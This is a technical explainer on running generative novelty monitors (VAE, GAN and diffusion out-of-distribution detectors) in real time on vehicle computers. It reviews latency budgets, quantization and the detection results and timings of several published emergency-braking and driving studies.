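# Running generative novelty monitors in real time on vehicle computers

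## What a generative novelty monitor does and how much time it has

A novelty monitor is a program that runs alongside an automated vehicle's perception network and flags camera frames unlike the network's training images. The perception network is the neural network whose output the vehicle acts on, such as an object detector that draws boxes around cars and pedestrians or a segmentation network that labels every pixel as "road", "person" and so on. Research papers usually call the monitor an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector. A generative monitor uses a model that has learned to produce images like the training images, and scores each new frame by how badly the model fits it. The model can be a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generative adversarial network (GAN) or a diffusion model. All three add work to a computer already busy running the perception network, so their usefulness depends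 on speed as well as accuracy.

The vehicle needs a second program because a typical perception network has no output reserved for unfamiliar input. A classifier divides a total probability of 1 among a fixed list of classes for any image. A frame full of spray still yields labels and confidence values, and the confidence may not drop when the labels are wrong. *Design Methodology for Deep Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran, 2022) gives the example of YOLO, a widely used object detector, which will probably miss obstacles in extreme rain if its training images contained none. If a monitor detects the rain, the vehicle can hand control to a person or move to a safe state. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) adds that a monitor should detect gradual shifts in the data as well as single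 odd inputs, since road layouts and other surroundings change after training.

Novelty is only a proxy for danger, because a perception network can fail on an ordinary frame and cope well with a strange one. Feng, Ng and Easwaran (2021), in *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications*, note that driving from town into countryside changes the whole background, and that a designer may well not want an alarm for this.

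### How each family scores a frame

A VAE has two halves. The encoder compresses a frame $x$ into a short list of numbers $z$, the latent variables, and the decoder rebuilds an image $\hat{x}$ from them. For each latent variable the encoder outputs a mean and a variance, which together describe a probability distribution $q(z \mid x)$. Training pushes up a lower limit on the log-probability that the model assigns to the training images. This limit is the evidence lower bound, which Feng and colleagues write as

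$$\log p(x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\left[\log p(x \mid z)\right] - \beta \, D_{KL}\left(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z)\right)$$

with $\beta = 1$ in the standard version. The first term on the right is large when the decoder rebuilds the frame accurately. The second contains a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It grows as the encoder's output moves away from the prior $p(z)$, usually a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 for every latent variable.

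Each term supplies a novelty score. The reconstruction error is the difference between the frame and its rebuilt version, for example $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$, the squared difference summed over all pixels. The latent score is the KL divergence itself. For the usual prior it has a simple form, with $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j^2$ as the mean and variance of latent variable $j$:

$$D_{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \ln \sigma_j^2 - 1\right)$$

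A latent variable with mean 0 and variance 1 adds nothing to the latent score, while one with mean 3 and variance 1 adds 4.5. Computing this score requires only the encoder, but computing the reconstruction error requires both the encoder and the decoder.

Neither score is guaranteed to detect novelty. Feng and colleagues describe a known failure in which a VAE trained on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs of common objects, assigns most pictures of house-number digits likelihoods in the same range as its training images. Earlier research that they cite attributes this to image complexity, because plain pictures are easy to rebuild even when they are new. Fog and darkness also make road scenes plainer, and Feng and colleagues designed a correction for image complexity with those conditions in mind. The latent score has a different weakness, which is that no mechanism controls which latent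 variable responds to rain and which to brightness, and the informative variables can change when engineers retrain the same architecture on other data.

GAN resynthesis uses a generator to turn the perception network's output, a map of predicted labels, back into a street scene. In a GAN, the generator trains against a discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. After training, the generator can work alone. Suppose a sofa lies on the road and the segmentation network labels it "road". The generator produces asphalt there, and the mismatch with the camera frame reveals the sofa. Simply subtracting one image from the other works poorly, because the generator may also produce a grey car where the real one is red, so designers often add another network that learns which differences matter. Resynthesis also adds delay because the generator cannot start until the labels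 exist.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program mixes random noise $\varepsilon$ into an image $x_0$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\, \varepsilon$$

where $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the noise level $t$ rises, and the network learns to predict $\varepsilon$ from $x_t$. A monitor can noise a new frame to some middle level, denoise it step by step and compare the result with the original. The model pulls the picture towards what it learned from familiar images, so unfamiliar content tends to come back altered. Too little noise leaves the strange object intact, and too much destroys the familiar parts as well. Each denoising step usually takes one network evaluation, that is, one forward pass through the network. If an evaluation takes 10 ms, fifty steps take half a second, and only three fit between two frames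 of a camera that runs at 30 frames per second.

### Execution time, response time and throughput

Much of the vocabulary for such limits goes back to Liu and Layland (1973), in *Scheduling Algorithms for Multiprogramming in a Hard-Real-Time Environment*. Execution time (they call it run-time) is the processor time that one run of a program needs without interruption. Response time is the span from the request, here the arrival of a frame, to the finished result, including any waiting. The deadline is the latest acceptable moment for that result; in their model it falls when the next request for the same program arrives. Throughput is the number of results per second. Utilisation is the fraction of time for which the processor is busy, which for programs with execution times $C_i$ and periods $T_i$ is

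$$U = \sum_i \frac{C_i}{T_i}$$

The frame period, the time between two camera frames, is 100 ms at 10 frames per second, 50 ms at 20 and 33.3 ms at 30. At 30 frames per second, a perception network that needs 20 ms per frame and a monitor that needs 10 ms give a shared processor a utilisation of 30/33.3, or 90%. If the perception network runs first, the monitor's execution time is 10 ms but its response time is 30 ms, because it has to wait. If a crowded junction then raises the perception network's time to 25 ms, the two programs together need 35 ms in every 33.3 ms. The backlog grows by 1.7 ms per frame, and after 20 frames the monitor is another full frame period behind.

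Liu and Layland proved that two periodic programs with well-chosen fixed priorities always meet their deadlines if utilisation stays below about 83%, and that this limit falls towards 69% as the number of programs grows. With two programs, the limit rises to 100% when the longer period is a multiple of the shorter one, as it is for a monitor that runs on every frame or every second frame. The proof assumes a single processor that can interrupt any program at any moment, and execution times that never change. Vehicle computers do not meet these assumptions. In *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Yano and Azumi (2026) explain that execution time varies with the scene, the hardware's state and whatever else is running, and that models covering only the CPU leave out the graphics processor and contention for memory. They conclude that designers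 cannot rule out rare deadline misses and must provide a fallback for them, such as an emergency stop.

A monitor can have high throughput and still deliver each result late. For example, a monitor might be split into four stages, each running on its own processing unit and taking one frame period of 33.3 ms. It delivers 30 results per second, but each result describes a frame that arrived 133 ms earlier. Splitting the work into more stages can raise throughput further without shortening this delay.

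In *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs*, Saito, Hagura and colleagues (2026) measured a production vehicle computer whose main chain, from camera to planned path, runs on a 100 ms cycle. It produces ten paths per second, but an average of 296 ms passes between the camera shutter and the planner's output, so each path uses an image about three cycles old. In *Building the Computing System for Autonomous Micromobility Vehicles*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2020) report a similar gap between output rate and latency in low-speed passenger pods and shuttles in commercial service. They required ten control commands per second and found that easier to meet than a latency target, because pipelining increases throughput but sensing, perception and planning must still run in sequence. Their computing latency averaged 164 ms and reached 740 ms in the worst case.

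That gap between average and worst case matters for a monitor on a shared processor. The field study *Towards Safety-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that perception took 74% of the computing system's response time, most of it for lidar, and slowed down when obstacles were close and dense. If a camera-based perception network slows in the same way, the monitor gets the least processor time in the busiest scenes.

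### What a delay costs on the road

A vehicle at speed $v$ covers $v \times L$ metres during a delay $L$. Yuhas and colleagues calculate that a car at 100 km/h travels 28 m if the monitor takes 1 s and 2.8 m if it takes 100 ms.

| Interval | Time | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Frame period at 30 frames per second | 33.3 ms | 0.9 m |
| Frame period at 20 frames per second | 50 ms | 1.4 m |
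| Frame period at 10 frames per second | 100 ms | 2.8 m |
| Shutter to planned path, mean (Saito and colleagues) | 296 ms | 8.2 m |
| Shutter to planned path, budget (Saito and colleagues) | 350 ms | 9.7 m |
| Slow monitor in the example of Yuhas and colleagues | 1,000 ms | 28 m |

The time allowed for processing is a design choice, and published limits differ a good deal. In *The Architectural Implications of Autonomous Driving*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2018) asked for processing within 100 ms, at least once every 100 ms. They wanted the machine to be quicker than human drivers, whose fastest possible action takes 100 to 150 ms and who need about 600 ms when they expect an interruption. They also recommended judging a system by its slowest runs, such as the 99.99th percentile, instead of its mean. The 350 ms limit of Saito and colleagues is more than three times as long, and it excludes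 the sensor capture before processing and the motion control after it. Their paper does not derive the figure, but because it comes from a production programme, it is probably the better guide to what current vehicles do. The 100 ms limit is better read as an aspiration.

Yu and colleagues calculate stopping distance by adding the distance covered during the delay to the braking distance $v^2/2a$, with a deceleration $a$ of about 4 m/s² for their vehicles. At 100 km/h, braking takes about 96 m, so another 100 ms of delay adds 2.8 m, or only 3%. But a car that starts to brake 2.8 m too late is still moving at about 17 km/h when it reaches the obstacle.

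These figures set two separate limits on a monitor. Its response time must fit within the reaction budget, and its execution time must fit within the part of each frame period that the perception network leaves free. A monitor that takes 100 ms per frame may fit easily within a 350 ms budget, but running it on all 30 frames per second would occupy three processors. A third quantity, detection delay, is the time from the start of the novel condition to the alarm, so it also includes the wait for the next frame and for any further frames the monitor collects before raising the alarm.

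### Shortcuts and 8-bit arithmetic

Designers can reduce a monitor's computing load in several ways. A VAE monitor can drop the decoder and rely on the latent score. Any monitor can process a smaller image, which saves time but risks losing small details that matter at urban intersections, a risk that *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes for driving networks. Quantization stores and computes the network's numbers with fewer bits, typically 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating point. A shared encoder lets the monitor reuse features that the perception network has already computed. Skipping frames lowers utilisation in proportion but lengthens the wait before the monitor processes the first novel frame. A diffusion monitor can take fewer denoising steps.

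Quantization needs a formula. In the form that Krishnamoorthi (2018), in *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference*, uses,

$$\text{integer} = \text{round}\left(\frac{\text{real value}}{\text{scale}}\right) + \text{zero point}$$

and the program then clips the result to the range 0 to 255. The scale is the size of one integer step, and the zero point is the integer that stands for the real value 0. Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, write the same mapping backwards, as real value = scale × (integer − zero point). They insist that zero have an exact integer because networks often pad the borders of an image with zeros. Conventions vary: *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (2020) defines the scale as the reciprocal and multiplies by it.

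If the values in one layer run from −2 to 6, the scale is 8/255, about 0.0314, and the zero point is 64. A value of 1.5 becomes 48 + 64 = 112, which converts back to 1.506. A value of 7 would become 287, so the program clips it to 255, which converts back to 5.99. Clipping matters in a novelty monitor because engineers set the range of a layer's outputs from sample data, normally familiar data, and a novel frame may push those outputs beyond it.

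Krishnamoorthi found that 8-bit weights make a network four times smaller. In the same study, 8-bit networks ran two to three times faster on the CPUs of 2018, and many classified images with accuracy within 2% of the original. Those accuracy figures measure how often a network picks the right class. A novelty score depends on the size of small differences, so the loss of accuracy has to be measured separately for each monitor.

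### Measuring detection and false alarms

A monitor gives each frame a score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The false-positive rate is the fraction of familiar frames that score above the threshold, and the true-positive rate is the fraction of novel frames that do. Plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold gives the ROC curve. The area under it, the AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen novel frame scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. If three familiar frames score 1, 2 and 3 and two novel frames score 2.5 and 4, the novel frame scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a monitor that scores every novel frame above every familiar one has an AUROC of 1.

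Yuhas and colleagues chose AUROC because it summarizes performance over a range of thresholds in one number. But a vehicle runs its monitor at a single threshold, which must keep false alarms rare. Two monitors with equal AUROC can differ widely in the share of novel inputs they detect at a low false alarm rate.

At 30 frames per second, a false-positive rate of 1% produces 18 false alarms per minute, or 1,080 per hour of ordinary driving. Reducing that to one per hour would require a rate of about 0.001%. Alarms are also less reliable when novelty is rare. If one frame in 1,000 is novel and the monitor catches 95% of those, then at the 1% rate, 100,000 frames produce 95 genuine alarms and 999 false ones.

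One remedy is to raise an alarm only after several high scores in a row. Requiring three adds a delay of two frame periods (67 ms, or 1.9 m at 100 km/h). If errors on successive frames were independent, this rule would cut a 1% false-alarm rate to one in a million frames, or roughly one false alarm in nine hours. The actual reduction is much smaller because neighbouring frames look almost alike, so a single harmless oddity, such as the mouth of a tunnel, can push dozens of frames in a row over the threshold.

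## Several reconstructions per frame in a simulated emergency-braking system

A VAE can produce several scores for a single frame, because its encoder outputs a distribution that can be sampled for any number of latent vectors. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, used this to make a reconstruction-error monitor less prone to false alarms. They tested it on an emergency-braking system in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The monitor detected unfamiliar rain reliably, but the extra reconstructions took a lot of processor time and made the alarm only slightly earlier.

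In the CARLA simulator, a car approaches a stopped vehicle from about 100 m away at 90 to 100 km/h. A small perception network estimates the distance from each camera image, which arrives every 50 ms, and a controller uses the distance and speed to set the braking force. CARLA's rain setting runs from 0 to 100 and affects the images but not the car's grip on the road. The training images covered settings from 0 to 20, and under those conditions the average distance error was 0.56 m. In one episode with heavier rain, the error grew to almost 11 m and the car hit the stopped vehicle.

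### From reconstruction errors to an alarm

The VAE learned from the same 8,160 images as the perception network. A further 2,040 images from the same conditions formed a calibration set, and the program stored one reconstruction error $\alpha_i$ for each of them in advance. While driving, it draws $N$ latent vectors for each frame $x$, decodes each one into an image $\hat{x}_k$, and computes the error $\alpha'_k = \|x - \hat{x}_k\|^2$. It then converts each error into a p-value,

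$$p_k = \frac{\left|\{i : \alpha_i \ge \alpha'_k\}\right|}{2040}$$

which is the fraction of calibration images that the VAE rebuilt at least as badly. If 20 calibration images have an error as large as the new one, the p-value is about 0.01. The approach comes from conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that judge new data against a calibration set.

A martingale combines the $N$ p-values into one number:

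$$M_t = \int_0^1 \prod_{k=1}^{N} \varepsilon \, p_k^{\varepsilon - 1} \, d\varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, while a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. $M_t$ therefore grows large only when many p-values are small. The integral averages the product over all values of $\varepsilon$, so no single value has to be chosen.

Finally, a cumulative sum carries evidence from frame to frame:

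$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln M_{t-1} - \delta\right)$$

The monitor raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The constant $\delta$ reduces the sum during ordinary driving. Cai and Koutsoukos write the formula with $M$ but ran it on its logarithm because $M$ becomes very large.

One of the settings was $N = 5$, $\delta = 5$ and $\tau = 49$. If all five p-values for a frame are 0.5, $M$ is 0.31, its natural logarithm is −1.2, and the sum stays at zero. If all five are 0.01, $M$ is about 8,050 and its logarithm is 9.0. Each such frame adds 4.0 to the sum, which passes 49 after 13 frames, or 0.65 s. The smallest p-value above zero is 1/2040, and five p-values of that size give a logarithm of 21.0, so four frames are enough. An image that the VAE rebuilds worse than every calibration image has a p-value of zero, which makes $M$ infinite, so a working program needs a floor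 such as 1/2040. The formula also uses the previous frame's $M$, which delays the alarm by one more frame.

The 2020 paper assumes that the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they were, $M$ would average 1 on familiar frames and exceed 1,000 on at most one frame in 1,000. The journal version, *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022), drops the assumption because all $N$ reconstructions come from a distribution that depends on the same input frame. If that frame is slightly hard to reconstruct, all $N$ errors tend to be slightly high.

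This affects the choice of $N$. If a familiar frame is harder to rebuild than 90% of the calibration images, every p-value is about 0.1. $M$ is then 5 with five reconstructions and about 2,900 with twenty, although the extra fifteen add almost no new information. The drain $\delta$ has to rise to compensate. In the settings that gave no false alarms, it was 5 for $N = 5$ and 18 for $N = 20$.

### What each reconstruction costs

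Cai and Koutsoukos timed the programs on a desktop computer with an RTX 2080 graphics card. The perception network had a median execution time of 3.91 ms. The VAE monitor took 18.71 ms for $N = 5$, 37.41 ms for $N = 10$ and 75.22 ms for $N = 20$. Its execution time grows linearly with $N$, at 3.74 to 3.76 ms per reconstruction.

They describe these times as much smaller than the sampling period, which was 50 ms for the braking system and 100 ms for a second test with a different driving controller. For $N = 20$ in the braking system this is wrong, since even the fastest run took 75.12 ms. A monitor that started on every frame would fall 25 ms further behind each time and would be a full frame period late after two frames. The largest values of $N$ that do fit, calculated from the median times, are:

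| Frame period | Monitor alone on the GPU | Perception network (3.91 ms) on the same GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms (20 frames per second) | 13 | 12 |
| 33.3 ms (30 frames per second) | 8 | 7 |

With these values, twelve reconstructions and the perception network together take 48.8 ms of every 50 ms, which leaves almost no margin. The perception network is unusually small because it outputs a single distance instead of boxes or labels for a whole scene. If it needed 20 ms per frame and the camera ran at 30 frames per second, there would be time for only three reconstructions.

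The encoder has to run only once per frame, since all $N$ latent vectors come from the same distribution. A program that ran it once would take a fixed time plus a smaller time per reconstruction. The measured times are instead strictly proportional to $N$, with no fixed part, which suggests that the program does avoidable work. *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos, 2021) explains the lack of a fixed time for a closely related monitor, which runs the whole VAE $N$ times.

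Cai and Koutsoukos also timed a network built much like the encoder alone, at 2.19 ms, which leaves about 1.55 ms for the decoder. Encoding once and decoding twenty times would therefore take a roughly estimated 33 ms, which fits within 50 ms. Decoding all twenty latent vectors as one batch might be faster still, since a graphics processor handles many similar calculations in parallel, but none of these papers reports a time for it.

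The absolute times depend on more than the graphics card. In 2022 Cai and Koutsoukos repeated the measurements with the same model of card and a newer desktop processor, and the medians fell to 15.49, 31.43 and 64.72 ms. The 2021 monitor took 11.96, 20.97 and 42.77 ms on a GTX 1080 Ti, an older card, even though its VAE also estimated the distance to the obstacle. The slowest run of twenty reconstructions on that machine took 49.13 ms, just within 50 ms. These differences probably come partly from software and from the work the CPU does between network runs, so the 3.74 ms figure applies to one desktop, not to the method in general. Later researchers re-timed the same detector on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby board.

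### What the extra time buys

The main test used 200 simulated episodes, each lasting about seven seconds. The rain stayed within the training range in 108 of them and exceeded it in the other 92. The table gives the fastest of the 2020 paper's settings that produced no false alarms or missed detections. Deep SVDD, in the last two rows, is a non-generative monitor. The last column adds the monitor's execution time to the detection delay, which the paper counts in simulated frames.

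| Monitor | Median execution time | Share of the 50 ms period | Mean detection delay | Delay plus execution time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, $N = 5$ | 18.71 ms | 37% | 19.84 frames (992 ms) | 1,011 ms |
| VAE, $N = 10$ | 37.41 ms | 75% | 18.65 frames (933 ms) | 970 ms |
| VAE, $N = 20$ | 75.22 ms | 150% | 18.46 frames (923 ms) | 998 ms |
| Deep SVDD, 10-frame window | 2.19 ms | 4% | 17.78 frames (889 ms) | 891 ms |
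| Deep SVDD, 20-frame window | 2.23 ms | 4% | 13.29 frames (665 ms) | 667 ms |

Going from five reconstructions to twenty saves 1.38 frames, or 69 ms, but adds 56.5 ms of execution time. The net gain is about 13 ms if no backlog builds up. On the RTX 2080 desktop a backlog would build up, so the monitor would have to skip frames and would lose the gain. The 1.38 frames may also not be a real effect of $N$, because two settings with $N = 10$ and no false alarms already differ by 0.65 frames.

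The delays look long mainly because the rain increases gradually. The rain setting starts between 0 and 10 and rises by 0.1 to 0.5 points per frame, and the delay count begins when the setting passes 20. At that moment the picture is almost the same as the wettest training images. Twenty frames later the setting is only 22 to 30, so the delay partly measures how long the rain takes to become visibly different.

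Sudden changes show the monitor's own delay more clearly. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression* (Cai, Li and Koutsoukos, 2020) used the same braking system but altered the camera images abruptly, with small pixel changes designed to mislead the distance estimate. The average delay ranged from 1 to 9 frames depending on the thresholds, with no false alarms or misses in 200 episodes. The shortest average delay, 1 frame, came from $N = 5$.

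A test on real images also shows little benefit from a larger $N$. In 2022 Cai and Koutsoukos used a Ford dataset to train the monitor on a drive in cloudy weather along freeways, bridges and overpasses, and tested it on a sunny drive through residential streets. The best average delay was 11.32 frames with five reconstructions and 11.30 with twenty. That camera ran at only 7 frames per second, so 11.3 frames took 1.6 s.

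The zero false-alarm counts are limited evidence that the monitors rarely raise false alarms. The 108 familiar episodes amount to less than 13 minutes of simulated driving, which is too little to show whether a monitor would stay below one false alarm per hour. Cai and Koutsoukos also appear to have tuned $\delta$ and $\tau$ on the same episodes that they report.

In the 2022 version, the values of $\ln M$ for familiar and novel frames overlapped by about 32%, so a threshold on single frames would have produced many false alarms. With the cumulative sum, there were almost none. The sum needs only an addition and a comparison per frame, whereas each reconstruction needs a pass through the VAE.

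### Reusing past frames with Deep SVDD

Deep support vector data description (Deep SVDD) is a network that learns to map familiar images close to a fixed point $c$. Its novelty score is the squared distance $\|\phi(x) - c\|^2$, where $\phi(x)$ is the network's output for image $x$. It has no decoder to generate images, so it produces one score per frame. To obtain several p-values, the monitor keeps the p-values of the last $N$ frames and computes the martingale over this sliding window, without a cumulative sum. Execution time stays near 2.2 ms for any window length because the older p-values are already in memory.

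With a 20-frame window, Deep SVDD raised the alarm 5.2 frames earlier than the VAE with twenty reconstructions, at about 3% of the execution time. At a constant 100 km/h, a car travels 7.2 m in 5.2 frames. The advantage was smaller on the Ford images, where the best average delay was 10.14 frames for Deep SVDD and 10.78 for the VAE. Consecutive frames are not independent, but each one adds new information about the road.

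This comparison changes both the score and the way the monitor collects evidence. Part of Deep SVDD's lead comes from the score, since the 2022 version reports that Deep SVDD's distances separated familiar from novel frames better than single reconstruction errors did. A fairer test of generative monitoring would use a VAE that reconstructs each frame once and keeps a window of past p-values. This monitor would need about 3.74 ms per frame on the RTX 2080 desktop, but the papers do not report testing it.

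A monitor can also use processor time to compute a better score. In one ordinary episode, the VAE's p-values dropped because it could not reconstruct a speed-limit sign, which was irrelevant to the distance to the obstacle. The 2021 monitor of Cai and colleagues can weight each pixel's error by that pixel's influence on the distance estimate. Computing the weights took about 5.5 ms, as long as two or three reconstructions on that machine.

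The benefit depended on the kind of novelty. When the training data contained no obstacles between 15 and 45 m away, the weights cut the number of missed detections in 50 episodes from 11–14 to 2 or 3. In the rain test, where the plain monitor made no errors, the weights introduced false alarms in 3 or 4 of 50 familiar episodes. With twenty reconstructions, the longest run time rose to 54.81 ms, over the 50 ms limit.

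A better rule for combining scores would take far less computation than another network run. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) compares two such rules, a newer martingale and a conformal martingale, on simulated images from a taxiing aircraft. The newer rule detected both sensor noise and an unfamiliar airport in fewer frames, and neither rule gave a false alarm in 100 repetitions.

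## Dropping the decoder and using 8-bit arithmetic on a Raspberry Pi

A VAE monitor on a small computer can save time by dropping the decoder and computing in 8-bit arithmetic. Feng and colleagues tried both on a Raspberry Pi 3B+ with a Coral Edge TPU, Google's USB accelerator for 8-bit neural networks. One encoder-only monitor went from 230.5 ms per frame to 20.6 ms, while a monitor that kept its decoder became slower. The fast monitors, however, raised many false alarms.

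### Scoring frames with the encoder alone

In *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021) built an encoder-only monitor around a β-VAE, a VAE trained with the KL term of the evidence lower bound multiplied by a β above 1. A higher β penalizes the encoder more for moving a latent variable away from the prior, so the encoder has to concentrate its information about the image in fewer variables. Ideally, each of these would respond to only one feature of the scene, such as rain, a property called disentanglement. When the model had 30 latent variables, they formed a single overlapping cluster at β = 1 and partly separated at higher values, but at β = 1.9 they carried too little information to be useful.

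An automatic search spent about 14 hours training candidate networks and ranking them by mutual information gap, and chose β = 1.4 and 30 latent variables. For each feature, the gap is the information that the best latent variable gives about the feature minus what the second-best gives, divided by the feature's entropy. The chosen network scored 0.0018, while a perfectly disentangled one would score 1. So either no single variable carried much information about rain or brightness, or several carried nearly the same amount.

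The next step is to choose which variables to monitor. Ramakrishna and colleagues grouped some of their simulated CARLA scenes by the feature that varied, with three scenes for rain and three for brightness. For each latent variable, they computed the average change in KL divergence between successive frames of each scene. In each group, they kept the four variables whose average differed most from scene to scene. Three variables were kept in both groups, which left five of the 30 to monitor.

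On the road, the novelty score of frame $x_t$ is the average KL divergence over the selected set $S$:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} D_{KL}\left(q(z_i \mid x_t) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0,1)\right)$$

The monitor compares this score with those of 2,000 calibration images to get a p-value, then combines the p-values of the last 20 frames in a martingale, as in the sliding-window monitor of Cai and Koutsoukos. None of these steps uses a reconstructed image, so engineers can delete the decoder after training. Training needs the decoder because, without a reconstruction term, the encoder could output the prior for every frame, bring its KL divergence to zero and learn nothing.

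The results below come from one core of a desktop processor. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the true-positive rate, so it is high only when both are high.

| β | Latent variables scored | F1 | Execution time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 5 selected of 30 | 96.98% | 74.09 ms |
| 1.0 | 5 selected of 30 | 95.83% | 75.39 ms |
| 1.0 | all 30 | 85.89% | 379.47 ms |

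Most of the gain in F1 came from selecting variables, and raising β to 1.4 added only about one point. The higher β seems to have mattered more for whichever of rain and brightness the monitor detected less well, since the lower of the two sensitivities rose from 63% to 96%. That increase is hard to interpret, however, because the paper swaps the formulas for precision and recall.

Scoring 30 variables instead of five added 304 ms, or about 12 ms per extra variable, even though the encoder does the same work in both cases. The KL formula for one variable takes a handful of arithmetic operations, so nearly all of the added time is probably overhead in the scoring program. This overhead also explains why the encoder-only monitor took 74 ms, while a reconstruction monitor took 53 ms on the same core. At about 12 ms per variable, the five selected variables would account for about 61 ms and the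 encoder for the remaining 13 ms. In this test, dropping the decoder reduced memory use from 3.6 GB to 2.49 GB but saved no time.

Dropping the decoder also means that the monitor can no longer show which pixels it failed to reconstruct, and gives only a numerical latent score. Ramakrishna and colleagues partly made up for this by using one variable as an indicator of rain and another as an indicator of brightness. When the simulated car entered an unfamiliar road in familiar weather, the monitor raised an alarm and both indicators stayed below their thresholds, as intended. However, the precision of this diagnosis was only 46%.

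The monitor also depends heavily on the chosen variables. If none of them responds to some kind of novelty, the score will not change, however obvious the novelty is in the image. Choosing them requires scenes labelled by feature, and the designers set the number to keep by hand. They had to repeat the procedure for nuImages, a set of real driving photographs, where the search selected β = 1.1 and the program kept four variables. Over 70 consecutive unfamiliar images, that monitor missed the first five, while its martingale was still growing, and flagged the other 65. At two images per second, this was a delay of 2.5 s.

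### An encoder for motion

Feng and colleagues objected that a monitor trained on colour images learns the scenery along with the hazards. They designed an encoder-only monitor that takes optical flow as its input. Optical flow is an estimate of how far each part of the picture has moved between two frames. It rests on the assumption that a point keeps its brightness $I$ over a very short time,

$$I(x + u,\; y + v,\; t + 1) = I(x,\; y,\; t)$$

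where $u$ and $v$ are the horizontal and vertical displacements in pixels. This gives one equation for two unknowns, so a flow program has to compare small neighbourhoods instead of single pixels. Distant scenery moves little and mostly drops out, while a car cutting into the lane stands out. In two simulated examples, adding fog barely changed the flow around the hazard.

One encoder processes the horizontal displacements and another the vertical ones, each with 12 latent variables. During training, a shared decoder rebuilds the flow from all 24. The novelty score is the sum of all the variables' distances from the prior, so this monitor needs no selection step.

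The designers also replaced the usual prior. Most flow values are close to zero, so they estimated the prior's variance from the training data and obtained 0.075 for horizontal and 0.04 for vertical motion on nuScenes, a set of real driving videos. The KL divergence contains a division by the prior's variance, which makes training unstable when that variance is small. They therefore used the squared Wasserstein distance, which for one latent variable is

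$$(\mu_q - \mu_p)^2 + (\sigma_q - \sigma_p)^2$$

with $q$ for the encoder's output and $p$ for the prior. On simulated hazards such as a car cutting in or crashing ahead, the new distance alone raised F1 from 0.644 to 0.792, and the fitted prior raised it to 0.884.

The full version of the monitor takes six flow fields at a time, computed from seven consecutive frames. At 25 frames per second, the six fields cover 240 ms, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 3.3 m. A single field covers 40 ms and about half a metre. The longer window helps the encoder separate an unusual movement from the constant motion of the road.

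Flow made the monitor much less dependent on the source of its training data. Feng and colleagues trained monitors on nuScenes and on Synthia, a simulated driving dataset, and tested each on the other dataset. The flow monitor trained on nuScenes lost at most 0.026 in AUROC on Synthia, and the one trained on Synthia lost 0.053 to 0.064 on nuScenes. They repeated the tests with a β-VAE and with the reconstruction detector of Cai and Koutsoukos, both of which use colour images. In six of those eight tests, the AUROC was around 0.5 or lower, which is no better than chance.

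The β-VAE in this comparison follows an earlier version of the design, which Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues presented as work in progress in 2020 in *Efficient Multi-Class Out-of-Distribution Reasoning for Perception Based Networks*. Feng and colleagues kept β at 1.4 for every dataset and scored nine latent variables. Because a different β did best in the nuImages search, their results may understate how well a fully tuned β-VAE can perform.

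On a workstation with a 3.5 GHz Xeon processor, the reconstruction detector took 12.7 ms per frame, the β-VAE 7.2 ms and the full flow monitor 7.6 ms. The encoder-only design saved time here, which supports the view that Ramakrishna and colleagues' slow result came from their scoring program. The flow monitor's 7.6 ms applies when five of the six flow fields are already in memory from earlier frames. If the camera stream drops a frame and the program has to recompute all six, the time rises to 26.3 ms.

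### Timings on the Raspberry Pi

The full flow monitor took about half a second per result on the Raspberry Pi, so Feng and colleagues cut its input from six flow fields to one. They then timed the reduced flow monitor and the two image-based detectors in 32-bit floating point on the Pi's own processor, and again in 8-bit form with the Edge TPU attached. Preparing the input means resizing the image or computing the optical flow.

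| Monitor | Arithmetic | Preparation | Network | Total | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (modified) | floating point | 9.9 ms | 336.6 ms | 346.5 ms | 101.0 MB |
| Reconstruction (modified) | 8-bit | 9.9 ms | 482.1 ms | 492.0 ms | 25.5 MB |
| β-VAE | floating point | 9.9 ms | 220.6 ms | 230.5 ms | 14.3 MB |
| β-VAE | 8-bit | 9.9 ms | 10.7 ms | 20.6 ms | 3.7 MB |
| Flow encoder, one field | floating point | 31.7 ms | 117.7 ms | 149.4 ms | 8.7 MB |
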